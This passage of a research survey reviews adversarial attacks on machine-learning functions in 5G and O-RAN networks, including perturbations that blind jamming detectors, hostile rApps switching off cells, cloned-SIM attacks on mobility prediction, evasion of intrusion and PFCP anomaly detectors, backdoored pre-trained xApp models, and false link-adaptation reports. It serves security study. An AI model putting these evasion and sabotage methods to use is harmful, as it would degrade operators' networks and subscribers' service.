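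This is the best argument for universal perturbations, but it depends on the size of the surrogate and the speed of the computer. Chiejina and colleagues attacked successfully in real time with single-step perturbations computed on the target's own small network. That network takes 44 milliseconds to classify a spectrogram, and a gradient takes perhaps a few times as long, so a surrogate of similar size should be able to compute a perturbation within half a second. Even the one-layer surrogate, which should be faster than the large networks, produced single-step perturbations that did more damage at a perturbation size of 0.3 than DenseNet's universal perturbation.

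Gajjar and colleagues used MobileNet for the network test because DenseNet was too slow for the single-step attack they wanted as a comparison. The radio link was again LTE. The universal perturbation made the detector miss the jamming, so the base station kept its fixed modulation, block errors rose and throughput fell. The single-step attack had less effect because the detector processed some spectrograms before the attacker had altered them.

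An accuracy of about 0.6 can still mean serious damage. If the universal perturbation of size 0.5 left every clean signal correctly classified, an overall accuracy of 0.598 would mean that the detector missed about 80% of the jammed ones. The researchers also attacked the version of the detector that uses performance measurements. Their surrogate agreed with this target 97.7% of the time, and a universal perturbation could again succeed with a small average change.

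### Switching off cells

An rApp has minutes or hours to make a decision, so the attacker has more time too. Gajjar and colleagues chose an rApp that saves power by switching off cells when demand is low. In its network, each sector has one large coverage cell and two smaller capacity cells. A convolutional network takes as input the share of each cell's radio resources in use and selects one of six actions, such as switching off one capacity cell or both.

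The attacker wants a particular wrong answer, since switching off both cells at a busy time does more harm than switching off one. A targeted universal perturbation pushes most inputs towards that answer. The researchers trained and attacked the model on 40 days of measurements from a real city's network, recorded every 15 minutes, but they altered the data offline.

At size 0.5, the perturbation designed on MobileNet produced the attacker's chosen answer in 68.8% of cases and a wrong answer of any kind in 90%. When the surrogate had the same design as the target, the figures were 78.6% and 95.3%. Results at smaller sizes were poor and erratic. The perturbation designed on DenseNet produced the chosen answer in 1.7% of cases at size 0.1, none at 0.2, 44.6% at 0.3 and 32.4% at 0.5. The researchers attribute these drops in success at larger sizes to clipping, which cuts off any change that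 would take a value out of range. An attacker who couldn't test the perturbation first would have trouble choosing a size.

To measure the effect on service, the researchers connected the rApp to Keysight's RICtest, a commercial emulator that simulated a base station with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the coverage cell, which became overloaded, and downlink throughput dropped sharply. The test involved no radio signal, and the emulated users followed a programmed pattern of demand.

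Gajjar and colleagues argue that only universal perturbations would scale to a large network, because attacking 500 inputs individually took almost 30 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds each. If the measurements arrive every 15 minutes, one computer could alter about 250 inputs per interval, and several computers could alter more. The time limit that matters for an xApp is therefore a minor obstacle here.

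A change of size 0.5 also misstates a cell's load by a large amount. Suppose a conventional rule switches off any cell using less than 20% of its resources. A hostile rApp could make that rule switch off a busy cell too, by changing the cell's reported usage from 60% to 15%. The experiment didn't compare the learned model with such a rule, so it doesn't show that the model made the network more vulnerable.

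### Defences

Chiejina and colleagues recommended distillation, which had failed to stop the packet-padding attack on slicing. Their version divides the first model's scores by a number called the temperature and trains the second model on the softer probabilities that result. If the scores for "jammed" and "clean" are 4 and 0, the first model gives "jammed" a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1 but 55% at 20. Under attack, the distilled detectors were 96% accurate on spectrograms and 98.3% on performance measurements, while adversarial training did worse.

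Gajjar and colleagues found instead that adversarial training protected better than distillation. Their attack had to increase the average change per pixel by only 0.05 to defeat a distilled detector, compared with 0.16 for an adversarially trained one. Differences in the adversarial training probably explain much of the disagreement. Chiejina and colleagues trained on alterations of a single size, 0.02, and then tested attacks up to five times as large. Gajjar and colleagues trained on seven sizes from 0.02 to 0.5, producing 10,500 altered examples from 1,500 originals.

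Distillation can also cause gradient masking, the problem that made neural receivers look robust to standard attacks. An attacker can avoid the distilled model's misleading gradients by computing gradients on a surrogate model. The earlier result was therefore weak evidence that distillation protects against attacks, even though the defended models had worked on the testbed.

Adversarial training still failed once the average change reached about 0.35, but that is about a third of each pixel's brightness range, and a simple check on the stored images might detect it. But the defenders had an advantage because they generated their training examples with the same surrogate that the attacker used. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that adversarial training can overfit to known attacks and may need too much computing power for radio access equipment. The O-RAN ALLIANCE nevertheless lists adversarial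 training and model distillation among its mandatory security requirements for machine learning.

Other defences protect the data or monitor the applications. *Toward a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* combines inspecting E2 messages, looking for measurements that don't fit recent ones, and repeatedly verifying that each xApp's code is unchanged. The code check would catch an attacker who modifies a running application, but not a vendor whose application was malicious from the start. Comparing measurements with recent ones is more promising against such a vendor, provided the check examines the records after other applications could have altered them.

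These checks could all miss a model that someone corrupted during training. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), the market for pre-trained xApp models is growing because many operators can't afford to train their own. A supplier could poison such a model by planting a backdoor in it, and wouldn't need to write to the database.

### Learned slicing control

The interference detector and the power-saving rApp choose between labels, but many proposed xApps use reinforcement learning to allocate resources. Gajjar and colleagues describe two 2024 studies that attacked such xApps. False signal measurements or small changes to a controller's information about the network reduced data rates and increased packet loss. Both studies assumed that the attacker had full access to the model.

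The jamming simulation in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* measures broken service agreements, which matter more to an operator than a controller's score. A learned controller has 11 blocks of spectrum to share among three slices. Broadband needs five blocks, low-latency traffic needs three and sensors need one. Each slice must keep a minimum data rate and have a set share of its requests served over the last 20 time slots: 85% for broadband, 95% for low-latency traffic and 80% for sensors.

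The attacker could jam five blocks at a time and learned which slices to target by detecting the short messages devices send to report failed reception. It mostly avoided broadband, because jamming that slice would use all five blocks, and jammed the other two slices together, which took four. Both then broke their service agreements at similarly high rates. After the jamming stopped, broadband recovered fastest, but all three slices eventually met their agreements again.

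Part of the delay comes from how the study counts violations. The low-latency slice makes about eight requests in 20 slots, so one failure reduces its success rate to 87.5%, below the required 95%. The slice remains in violation until the failed request drops out of the 20-slot window, even if the controller has already recovered.

The simulation also makes it hard to attribute the violations to the learned controller. The three slices need nine blocks in total and the base station has 11, so a controller could serve every request. A jammer would still spoil the transmissions it hit. The violations therefore show how jamming affects sliced services, but measuring how much the controller's mistakes add would require a comparison with that simple rule.

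### Analytics that leave the network

An outsider might also reach an O-RAN controller through Y1, an interface that supplies radio network analytics to authorised users, which can be the operator's own applications or outside companies. ETSI requires both sides to authenticate each other with certificates and to encrypt the connection. But according to Ganiyu and colleagues, the specification doesn't define detailed auditing of what users do with the data after they log in.

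They tested a Y1 user with valid credentials that secretly forwarded the analytics to a jammer. The open-source controller didn't support Y1, so they added it themselves and chose nine measurements, some of which the specification doesn't explicitly list. The radio link was again 4G. The jammer received an update on the cell's traffic every second and transmitted only if data were flowing.

| Jammer | Time spent transmitting | Loss of data rate |
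|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 45.4% |
| Guided by Y1 | 73% | 40.5% |
| Random | 56% | 23.4% |

The guided jammer caused most of the damage that the continuous jammer did, while transmitting 27% less. In a second test, the jammer learned to recognise different levels of traffic and attacked only the busiest periods. When it was limited to jamming a quarter of the time, it reduced the data rate by 18.1%, compared with 11.9% for random jamming. When it was limited to a tenth of the time, it had almost no advantage, with a reduction of 11.5% compared with 11.1%.

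This attack is jamming with better information, not an adversarial example, because the attacker doesn't change any model's input. A jammer near the base station could detect much of the same activity with its own receiver, but Y1 provides measurements from inside the network that an outsider would otherwise have to infer.

Gajjar and colleagues suggest a more ambitious use of the analytics, in which a Y1 user trains a surrogate model on them and designs radio perturbations to mislead an xApp. The attacker would still have to deliver those perturbations through the radio path, which Ganiyu and colleagues did not attempt in their experiment. The controllers can also accept outside information through part of the A1 interface, so a dishonest data supplier might alter a model's input without installing an application. Gajjar and colleagues list this threat but tested only hostile applications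 already inside the controllers.

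## What has been shown against the core network and its signalling?

The core network uses machine learning mainly to predict what subscribers will do and to look for attacks. The predictions come from the NWDAF, which subscribes to event reports from other core functions. According to *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025), the NWDAF can filter these reports by slice or application, and can have one part that trains models and another that supplies analytics. The 3GPP standard defines the NWDAF's interfaces and uses but leaves the choice of model open. Separate detectors can read copies of core traffic, either subscribers' data or the control messages between network functions.

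What an attacker can do depends on which of these inputs they can reach.

| Model | Input | What a subscriber can influence | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility prediction in the NWDAF | Which base stations a device used, and when | The movements and connections of their own devices | Other subscribers' records |
| Intrusion detector on user traffic | Flow records with duration, bytes and packets | The size, number and timing of their own packets | The finished flow records |
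| Detector on radio-control (RRC) and registration (NAS) messages | Message types and temporary identities | Messages from their own devices | Stored copies of the messages |
| Detector on session control (PFCP) | Fields of messages between core functions | Only how often their own sessions start, change and end | The messages themselves |
| Detector on older signalling (SS7, Diameter, GTP) | Identities, locations and routing addresses | Only their own location and sessions | The messages themselves |

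### Predicting where phones will go

Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on mobility models in the NWDAF in *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks*, and knew of no earlier study of such attacks. An operator could use such a model to prepare handovers and to reserve computing capacity near a phone's next location. The researchers had no real records, so they used a simulator from Ericsson with the base station layout of Airtel, an Indian operator. They simulated 10,000 subscribers of each of three types for five days: office workers who commute, taxi drivers who move at random, and street vendors who walk around a small area. The models learned from the first four days and predicted the fifth.

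A prediction counted as correct only if the model got both the base station and the length of the stay right. Without an attack, accuracy was 75.2% for office workers, 44.8% for taxi drivers and 37.6% for street vendors.

The most effective attack used pairs of devices with cloned SIM cards. Each pair shares one identity, and its two devices stay in different places and take turns connecting. A single subscriber therefore seems to the network to jump back and forth, sometimes farther than anyone could travel in the time. Accuracy on the office workers' data fell from 75% to 40% with 100 hostile devices. Groups of five or ten clones had less effect. Carrying many devices along a route, which imitates a stunt that created a fake traffic jam in Google Maps, had almost no effect.

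Average accuracy fell to 40%, but accuracy for legitimate subscribers did not change. The model predicts each subscriber's movements from that subscriber's own history, so the hostile devices lowered the average only by adding their own unpredictable movements to it. In the data for testing the defence, 10,000 office workers produced 110,811 records, or about 11 each, while 200 paired devices produced 142,560, or about 1,426 for each cloned identity. 100 of these devices would contribute 39% of all records. If the model got all of those records wrong and did as well as before on the rest, average accuracy would be 46%, which accounts for most of the drop. An operator who averaged over subscribers instead of records would see accuracy fall by less than half a percentage point.

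Al Atiiq and colleagues classify this as an attack on a model in use, which would make it evasion, but the harm they expect for other subscribers comes from poisoning. In their scenario, the operator sees accuracy fall, concludes that people have changed how they move, and retrains the model on data that include the hostile records. They did not test this step. The model's inputs include the subscriber's identity and home base station, so a retrained version might learn the hostile pattern separately and still predict everyone else well. Without retraining, the damage is limited to the capacity the network reserves for devices that never arrive.

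The proposed defence is k-means clustering, which sorts records by similarity into a chosen number of groups, here two. It separated the hostile devices easily because their connections all lasted the same length of time, while legitimate ones varied. An attacker could vary the lengths too, though longer stays would produce fewer records. K-means also returns two groups when nobody is attacking, so the operator would have to decide whether either group is hostile. A simple check for impossible speeds, or for identities that change base station 1,400 times a day, would catch this attack without clustering.

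*Adversarial ML Attack on Self Organizing Cellular Networks* (2019) attacked a detector of abnormal performance indicators in a cellular network. Adversarial training restored much of the detector's performance.

### Getting botnet traffic past a detector

Devices in a botnet exchange messages with a server that the attacker runs, and an intrusion detector is designed to recognise this traffic from flow records. The attacker controls both ends of the connection, so they can delay packets and add junk in either direction, whereas an ordinary subscriber can't control a service provider's replies.

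Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a random forest for each of six botnet families in CTU-13, the campus recordings also used in the slicing case study. They then lengthened the malicious flows by 1 to 120 seconds, added 1 to 1,024 bytes in either direction, and added 1 to 100 packets, separately and in combination, recalculating dependent features such as bytes per second. On average, the detectors caught 97% of the original malicious flows but only about 15% of those with the largest changes. The attacker did not need access to the model or feedback from it.

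The team also adapted distillation to random forests. If 69 of 100 trees classify a flow as malicious, a second forest is trained on the value 0.69 instead of the label "malicious". This defence clearly improved detection of the flows with the largest changes, but only to close to 50%.

The share of malicious flows that evade detection depends heavily on which changes the attacker can make. In *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic* (2020), 35.5% evaded the classifier when the attack could only lengthen them, 58.8% when it could also shorten them, and 95% with the fewest restrictions. The lowest figure is the most realistic because malware can't always finish sooner, though it can always wait longer.

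An attack's success also depends on the detector. *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) compared random forests with two graph neural networks, which also learn from the pattern of connections between computers. Changes to flow features that defeated the random forest barely affected the graph networks, even when the changes were largest. Padding a message doesn't change which computers communicate, but an attacker could still alter the graph by opening extra connections.

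None of these detectors was trained on 5G traffic, and the 2019 experiments changed flow records rather than packets. *NetGuise* (2026) shows the problem with such shortcuts. It studies classifiers that label a connection from its first packets, and some of the simpler methods it compares evaded them with invalid packet sequences. Its tests include mobile traffic, but the main test gives the attacker all of those first packets in advance, so it gives an upper limit on the attack's success rather than a result for live traffic.

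A botnet's operator can infer the detector's decisions from which traffic is blocked, an advantage over a radio attacker. Zolotukhin and colleagues describe an attack that uses this feedback to train a reinforcement learning agent. The agent earns a reward for each altered flow that the detector lets through, and it doesn't need to know which features the detector uses.

The attacker still gets only a yes or no for each flow. If the operator suspends a device after one detection, the attacker loses an infected device with every failed attempt.

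### Hiding attacks on session control

The core's Session Management Function uses the Packet Forwarding Control Protocol (PFCP) to control how the User Plane Function forwards each subscriber's packets. PFCP doesn't authenticate its messages, so someone who can inject them into this link can delete a subscriber's session or make the network drop the subscriber's data. A detector may be the only way to notice such an attack.

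*SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether such an attacker could also evade the detector. The data came from 5G-Attacks, a public dataset of core network traffic, which supplied 21,341 normal packets for training, and 4,732 normal packets and 1,085 attack packets for the final test. Of the attack packets, 1,026 belong to a flood of unwanted messages. The other 59 come from four attacks that delete sessions, change forwarding rules, corrupt session recovery or create sessions with inconsistent data.

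The team trained twelve anomaly detectors, which learn what normal packets look like and flag packets that differ. They also built four ensembles that each combine the scores of five detectors. After cleaning, each packet had 33 features, 28 of them from PFCP.

To preserve the attack, the researchers allowed changes only to a set $J$ of features. The attacker looks for an altered packet $p'$ that solves

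$$\min_{p' \equiv p}\big[D(F(p')) - \tau\big]_+ \quad \text{with} \quad F(p')_i = F(p)_i \ \text{ for all } i \notin J.$$

$F$ turns a packet into features, $D$ gives its anomaly score, and $\tau$ is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. $\equiv$ means that $p'$ still follows the protocol and does the same harm as $p$. The bracket is zero once the score falls below $\tau$.

Manca and colleagues chose $J$ by hand and do not list its members, which makes the results difficult to check. Their descriptions of the attacks suggest what it might contain. A forged deletion must keep its message type and the identifier of a live session to have any effect. The flood uses random sequence numbers, so an attacker could probably change those freely.

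The attacker doesn't know the model but sees its score for every attempt. A genetic algorithm searches for changes that lower the score, with up to 100 attempts per packet. The researchers tried two versions of the algorithm and tested each detector on raw features and on features rescaled to limit the influence of extreme values.

The table shows the share of attack packets detected before and after the more successful version. The "after" figures combine the published detection and evasion rates. One detector missed 47% of the unaltered attack packets but has an evasion rate of zero, so the evasion rates must count only packets that the detector caught before they were altered.

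| Detector | Raw features, before | Raw features, after | Rescaled, before | Rescaled, after | Alarms that were real, rescaled, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram (HBOS) | 97.7% | 1.6% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 86% |
| Isolation Forest | 95.8% | 48.9% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 66% |
| Principal component analysis | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 36% |
| Nearest neighbours | 53.3% | 0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 99.8% |
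| Local outlier factor | 73.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 35% |
| Ensemble HKLIP | 100% | 1.6% | 98.8% | 49.4% | 99.5% |
| Ensemble HKLIF | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% | 95% |

The ensembles were the best detectors before the attack but among the worst after it. An operator who chose a detector by its ordinary accuracy would have picked one that the attacker could evade at least half the time. The ensembles' high scores may also be partly due to an easier task. The researchers trained the last stage of each ensemble on a validation set that they describe as free of attacks, but their own counts show that it included 1,085 attack packets of the same five types.

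Isolation Forest with rescaled features looks like the best compromise, but it raised an alarm for about 12% of normal packets. If one packet in 10,000 were hostile, there would be about 1,200 false alarms for every hostile packet.

The flood largely determines all these percentages. A detector that caught every flood packet and missed the other four attacks completely would score 94.6%, the same as the histogram method with rescaled features. The table is therefore little evidence of how well the methods detect forged deletions, of which the test set contains 13.

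The assumption that the attacker can see the score is generous. Someone who learned only whether a message had taken effect couldn't tell which failed attempts had come close, so the genetic algorithm would have nothing to build on until an attempt succeeded by luck. The researchers also tried random changes, which evaded only two of the sixteen detectors on raw features and one on rescaled features. But they allowed one random attempt per packet, compared with 100 guided ones, so it isn't clear how much of the attack's success came from seeing the score.

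Manca and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not turn the altered features back into packets and replay them. *SAGE-5GC* is therefore a test on a dataset, although it limits the attacker more realistically than most. An ordinary subscriber could not carry out the attack, because it requires sending PFCP messages from inside the core.

### Radio-control, registration and roaming messages

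Outsiders can reach some signalling more easily. A phone connecting to a base station first exchanges RRC messages, which set up the radio link, and then NAS messages, which register it with the core. Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Description to Detection* that some of the earliest RRC messages have no integrity protection. An attacker with a software-defined radio can send a connection request under another subscriber's temporary identity, and the network then drops the real subscriber without warning. This attack exploits the protocol rather than a machine-learning model, but anyone with a transmitter could also send input to a detector that reads these messages.

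Nobody seems to have used that route for an adversarial example. The closest test is the lookalike-letter attack in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, which needs a malicious xApp. The researchers had 1,016 messages, including 20 attacks of the kind just described, and altered five. All ten versions of a conventional detector, an autoencoder, crashed at the first altered message.

The crash is a software fault more than an error by the model, since the program had no way to encode an unfamiliar character. Error handling would prevent it, although the detector might then skip the altered messages. An outsider couldn't cause the fault by radio, because the phone sends a code for each message type and the network's own software writes out the name.

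The same study proposed a large language model as a replacement. It processed every message without crashing but detected attacks poorly, with F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.32. In the later paper, Dayaratne and colleagues gave the language model a short description of the attack and one earlier message for comparison, and it detected the attack perfectly. Its detection became much worse when they added more of the earlier messages. A natural test of whether this weakness matters would be to surround a forged request with ordinary ones, which an attacker outside the network could do.

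Older signalling protocols carry calls, roaming and data sessions between networks. SS7 dates from traditional telephony, Diameter serves 4G, and GTP sets up the tunnels that carry mobile data. A search of preprints found no study of adversarial examples against detectors for SS7 or Diameter. The search did not cover roaming or floods of registration requests separately, so studies of those may exist.

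Researchers have built detectors for these protocols, and their tests suggest what an adversarial example would have to achieve. In *Unsupervised Cross-Protocol Anomaly Analysis in Mobile Core Networks via Multi-Embedding Models Consensus*, Garg and Amaral Cejas (2026) grouped SS7, Diameter and GTP messages by subscriber and minute into 219,294 records. They created artificial anomalies by swapping one group of fields, such as the visited network, between two records. Each message remained valid by itself but contradicted the others. They converted the records into vectors with six language-embedding models, then ran a detector on each model's vectors to find unusual records.

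Between them, the six detectors flagged 44% of the records, far too many to investigate. All six flagged 0.97%, and every record flagged by five or more was artificial. An attacker who forged only an SS7 message would risk creating a contradiction like those in the artificial records, and would have to send matching messages in the other protocols to avoid it. The experiment measures how well the detectors find inconsistencies, but because the swaps were not designed to evade them, it doesn't measure how they would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

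### Attacks that don't need a model

A fake base station imitates an operator's base station so that nearby phones connect to it. It can then collect subscribers' identities, track them or push their phones onto an older network with weaker encryption. The attack works because phones can't verify a base station when they first connect.

Machine learning is used only to detect fake base stations. *Gotta Detect 'Em All* (2024) presents FBSDetector, a phone app that checks NAS and RRC messages for signs of fake base stations. A second model in the app recognised 21 kinds of multi-step attack with 86% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 3.3%.

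In *Devilray*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) later tested seven detectors, including FBSDetector, against more varied attackers and found blind spots in all of them. They derived 2,592 working configurations from the behaviour of a commercial fake base station, which sells for $50,000, and from other behaviour that the 4G standard permits. Unlike most research prototypes, the commercial device could copy a real cell's identifiers, adjust its power and hop between frequencies.

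These failures come close to adversarial examples, but Oh and colleagues did not compute any change against a model. They used settings that a real operator of such a device might choose anyway, so a detector that fails on them has a more basic problem than sensitivity to perturbations. The study covers only 4G, and the team left standalone 5G for future work.

Malformed messages are another kind of protocol exploit. One attack in the 5G-Attacks dataset sends tunnel numbers outside the permitted range, which crashes the User Plane Function because the software doesn't check them. *SAGE-5GC* adds an adversarial example to hide an exploit that already works.

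The clearest contrast is an experiment from October 2026, in which Valiakos, Psaltis and colleagues attacked the F1 link between the central and distributed units of an O-RAN base station (*Security evaluation of 6G-oriented and O-RAN networks through targeted attacks*, 2026). An attacker with access to this link broke the real distributed unit's connection and put an impostor in its place. The central unit accepted the impostor because it presented the right identifiers. The attacker could then read messages from an electric vehicle charger, including customer identifiers and meter readings.

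The whole network ran on virtual machines, with a simulated radio link. Its near-real-time controller only monitored the network, and no step of the attack involved a trained model. The attack depended on the F1 link having no authentication or encryption, and on the operator having turned off encryption of user data. Valiakos and colleagues do not claim that it would work with those protections in place. They plan to add anomaly detection for F1 messages, which would give a future attacker a model to evade.

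## How close have these attacks come to operational networks?

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues could not find a 5G network with machine learning on which to test their attacks. By late 2026, neural networks were handling live customer traffic in several operators' base stations. The attack experiments discussed so far have used operational networks only as a source of recorded data. The false quality reports came from altered recordings of two phones, and Gajjar and colleagues altered 40 days of a city's cell measurements offline.

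### Models that handle live traffic

Link adaptation is the learned function with the best-documented use. It sets the modulation and the amount of error correction whenever a base station sends data to a phone. If the resulting data rate is too high for the signal, the data don't arrive, and if it is too low, the base station wastes capacity. Ericsson (2026) describes software that predicts rapidly changing radio conditions with a neural network running on the company's own radio network hardware.

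Bell Canada ran the first field test of Ericsson's link adaptation software on its live network in 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Bell Canada tests Ericsson's AI-native link adaptation tech*. In May 2026, Ericsson and T-Mobile began large-scale commercial trials of the software on live traffic in the United States. They reported almost 10% more data per unit of spectrum and download rates up to 15% higher than with the older rule-based method. A trial on Orange Spain's live network in Madrid followed in July, using equipment that was already installed, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*.

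Ericsson now sells the software. Wireless Design Online (2026) lists six features that went on sale in the second quarter of 2026: link adaptation, positioning, beamforming, coordination between network layers, and two that deal with monitoring data. RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson AI in RAN* gives the third quarter as the target for full deployment, but this does not confirm that T-Mobile finished on time.

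How many networks have gone beyond trials is harder to establish. *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Ericsson had around 15 customers in "live AI-RAN deployments or trials" in September, but this figure combines deployments and trials. In November, the company's technology chief estimated that about 60,000 network nodes were running AI-RAN. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026) repeats that estimate, with gains of 20% to 25%, but also cites a news report of gains of only about 10% at 60,000 base stations. The blog found no Ericsson document that reconciles the two accounts. The number of nodes is a supplier's estimate reported second-hand, though it suggests use well beyond a few test sites.

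The Australian operator Optus also reported live-network gains in link adaptation and in predicting and compensating for coverage gaps, according to *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026). The same article cites SK Telecom's warning that such features are hard to extend across equipment from several suppliers. AT&T and Verizon measured improvements in throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage, according to *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026). However, AT&T's March announcement (AT&T, 2026) concerned a demonstration of Ericsson's link adaptation on an Intel processor, not a live network.

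Learned control is also reaching the slower controllers. Verizon and Ericsson plan a nationwide rollout of a platform that runs rApps, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*. They had already used AI in a live network to reshape antenna coverage and steer traffic between cells. One rApp raised download throughput by up to 8.9%.

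AT&T's network technology chief told a conference that AI already makes about 700,000 changes to the operator's network every day, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Network X Americas*. That is about eight a second, far too many for engineers to review individually. The number doesn't show which models make the changes or whether a customer could influence their inputs.

The term "AI-RAN" can be misleading because it also covers base stations that share their computers with unrelated AI software. In October, Nokia's chief executive said that the company's AI-RAN platform was nearing commercial deployment. Tomás (2026), in *Nokia says AI-RAN nears commercial deployment as radio networks grow 10%*, reports that T-Mobile had completed a live voice call on it and that Elisa had run voice, mobile data and AI workloads on it simultaneously. Blackman (2026), in *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into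 live network testing*, reports that Orange was preparing to test the platform in its live network. A successful call shows that the platform works as a base station, but not that a learned model decoded the signal.

Standards don't reliably show whether operators use machine learning. 3GPP doesn't specify which model the core network's NWDAF must use, so an operator can follow the standard without using machine learning. A supplier can also introduce a learned model without waiting for a standard. For example, the base station must signal the modulation to the phone, but the standard doesn't prescribe how to select it.

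| Function | State in late 2026 | Closest attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Link adaptation | On sale, with live deployments and trials | False quality reports, on a dataset |
| Beamforming | On sale | Wrong beam selection, in simulation |
| Cell shaping and traffic steering by rApps | Used in a live network; nationwide rollout planned | Hostile rApp that switches off cells, with an emulator |
| Mobility prediction in the core network | Standard interfaces, with the model left open | Cloned SIM cards, in simulation |
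| Neural receiver | Laboratory radios | Crafted signals, in simulation |

Attack research and deployment have focused on different functions. None of the fourteen attacks in the 2022 survey by Zolotukhin and colleagues targets link adaptation. Modulation recognition, which researchers have studied heavily, isn't among the six features Ericsson sells.

### Link adaptation as a target

A phone can influence link adaptation because the base station relies on the phone's reports. In the conventional method, the phone reports signal quality and then whether each block of data arrived. The base station uses the delivery reports to correct its estimate of signal quality. For example, it might lower the estimate by 0.9 dB after every failure and raise it by 0.1 dB after every success. These adjustments balance when one block in ten fails.

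An attacker with a modified phone could abuse this rule without knowing any machine learning. If the phone reported half of its blocks as lost, the estimate would fall by an average of 0.4 dB per block, or 10 dB after 25 blocks. The base station would then use a much slower modulation than necessary.

The attacker's own connection would suffer first, but other customers could lose capacity too. Sending 10 megabits in one second takes 2 MHz of spectrum at 5 bits per second per hertz, and 10 MHz at 1 bit per second per hertz. A scheduler that kept the attacker's phone at its usual data rate would take the extra 8 MHz from other customers. One that gave each phone a fixed share of the time would confine most of the damage to the attacker.

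A neural network might make this abuse harder by learning to ignore implausible reports, or easier by reacting strongly to a particular sequence that the simple rule would average out. Ericsson's announcement of the T-Mobile trials doesn't list the model's inputs, and it gives results for efficiency and speed but not for resistance to false reports. The closest evidence is still the case study in which ten false reports disturbed a model's predictions. That model received one report a second and predicted the next, whereas Ericsson's responds to radio conditions in real time. The experiment therefore makes false reports a plausible threat to learned link adaptation, but it doesn't establish how much they would affect the commercial product.

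The rApps at Verizon present a different obstacle, because Gajjar and colleagues' attack needs a hostile application inside the controller. An operator that ran only its own applications and those of its main supplier would be much less exposed than one that installed software from many companies. The attacker would have to compromise the operator's or main supplier's developers, or find another way to alter the measurements.

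### A neural receiver in a corridor

Neural receivers are further from commercial use. *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a ... Neural Receiver* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test that sent standard 5G uplink signals over the air in an indoor corridor with a corner. A fixed software radio acted as the base station and a movable one as the phone, each connected to a small computer with a graphics processor.

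The researchers trained the receiver specifically for that corridor. They scanned the corridor with radar, corrected the 3D model by hand, and assigned materials such as concrete, wood and glass to its surfaces. Software then traced simulated radio paths through the model to produce 28,671 channel records for training. The receiver has about 435,000 parameters. Like the neural receivers that Saini and colleagues attacked in simulation, it passes its results to a conventional 5G decoder.

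Chen and colleagues compared it with a conventional receiver and a neural receiver trained on 3GPP's general channel models. The table gives mean upload rates in megabits per second at three of the five positions.

| Position of the phone | Neural, trained for the corridor | Conventional | Neural, trained on general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: direct path to the base station | 23.9 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
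| 4: around a corner | 16.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 5: no direct path | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0 |

The corridor-trained receiver was the fastest at all five positions. The general neural receiver was slower than the conventional one at all three positions in the table, and it delivered no data at position 5. A neural receiver can therefore fail in surroundings that its training didn't cover, even without an attack.

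The test goes considerably beyond simulation because the signal travelled over the air between real radios. But it involved one user, one antenna at each end and about 18 MHz of spectrum. Commercial base stations often use far wider channels and dozens of antennas, and they serve many moving phones at once. The test positions were also in the same corridor used to train the model. Chen and colleagues list multiple antennas and faster processing as future work.

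The experiment also didn't include an attacker, so the results don't show whether a crafted signal would harm this receiver more than noise would. Training for each site could complicate an attack, because a perturbation designed for one site's receiver might not work at the next. But it could also help a determined attacker, who could scan the same building and train a surrogate on similar simulated paths. The experiment didn't test which effect would be larger.

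### Would an operator recognise an attack?

Public incident records are a weak test of whether anyone has used an adversarial example against a mobile network, because an operator would first notice ordinary problems such as slow downloads, dropped connections or a badly chosen beam. The effect of a crafted radio signal usually looks like jamming, false reports could seem to come from a faulty phone, and a wrong prediction could look like a sign that the model needs retraining.

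To identify the cause, engineers would need the model's input from the moment of the error and evidence that someone had altered it on purpose. For a radio attack, this means keeping raw signal samples, which operators normally have no reason to store for long. In Chiejina and colleagues' testbed, 10 milliseconds of samples took up 614 kilobytes. At that rate, recording a single narrow 4G channel for one day would take about 5.3 terabytes.

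Even with the recording, an engineer might not find clear signs of an attack. Some perturbations resemble natural noise, and the detector in the *Magmaw* experiments did little better than chance at separating perturbed signals from clean ones. Running the recording through the model again could reproduce the error, but that wouldn't prove an attack, because an unlucky combination of noise and fading can also cause an error. Finding the same pattern in many failed blocks would be stronger evidence.

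Attacks on stored data should leave clearer traces. If a hostile xApp changed a spectrogram, the controller's log could show which application wrote to the database and when. An operator that kept both the original measurement and the altered record could also compare them. But the operator would need detailed enough access logs and a reason to look.

An operator that identified an attack might not publish it, because disclosure could worry customers, expose a supplier's weakness or help other attackers. It might also report the event only as interference or a software fault. The absence of a published case would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare, particularly if they caused only small losses.

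### Why researchers test elsewhere

A lack of equipment was one obstacle that stopped Apruzzese and colleagues in 2022. That obstacle has eased because operators can now buy base stations with machine-learning models, but an independent researcher still needs access to the hardware, a software licence, and enough information to interpret the results.

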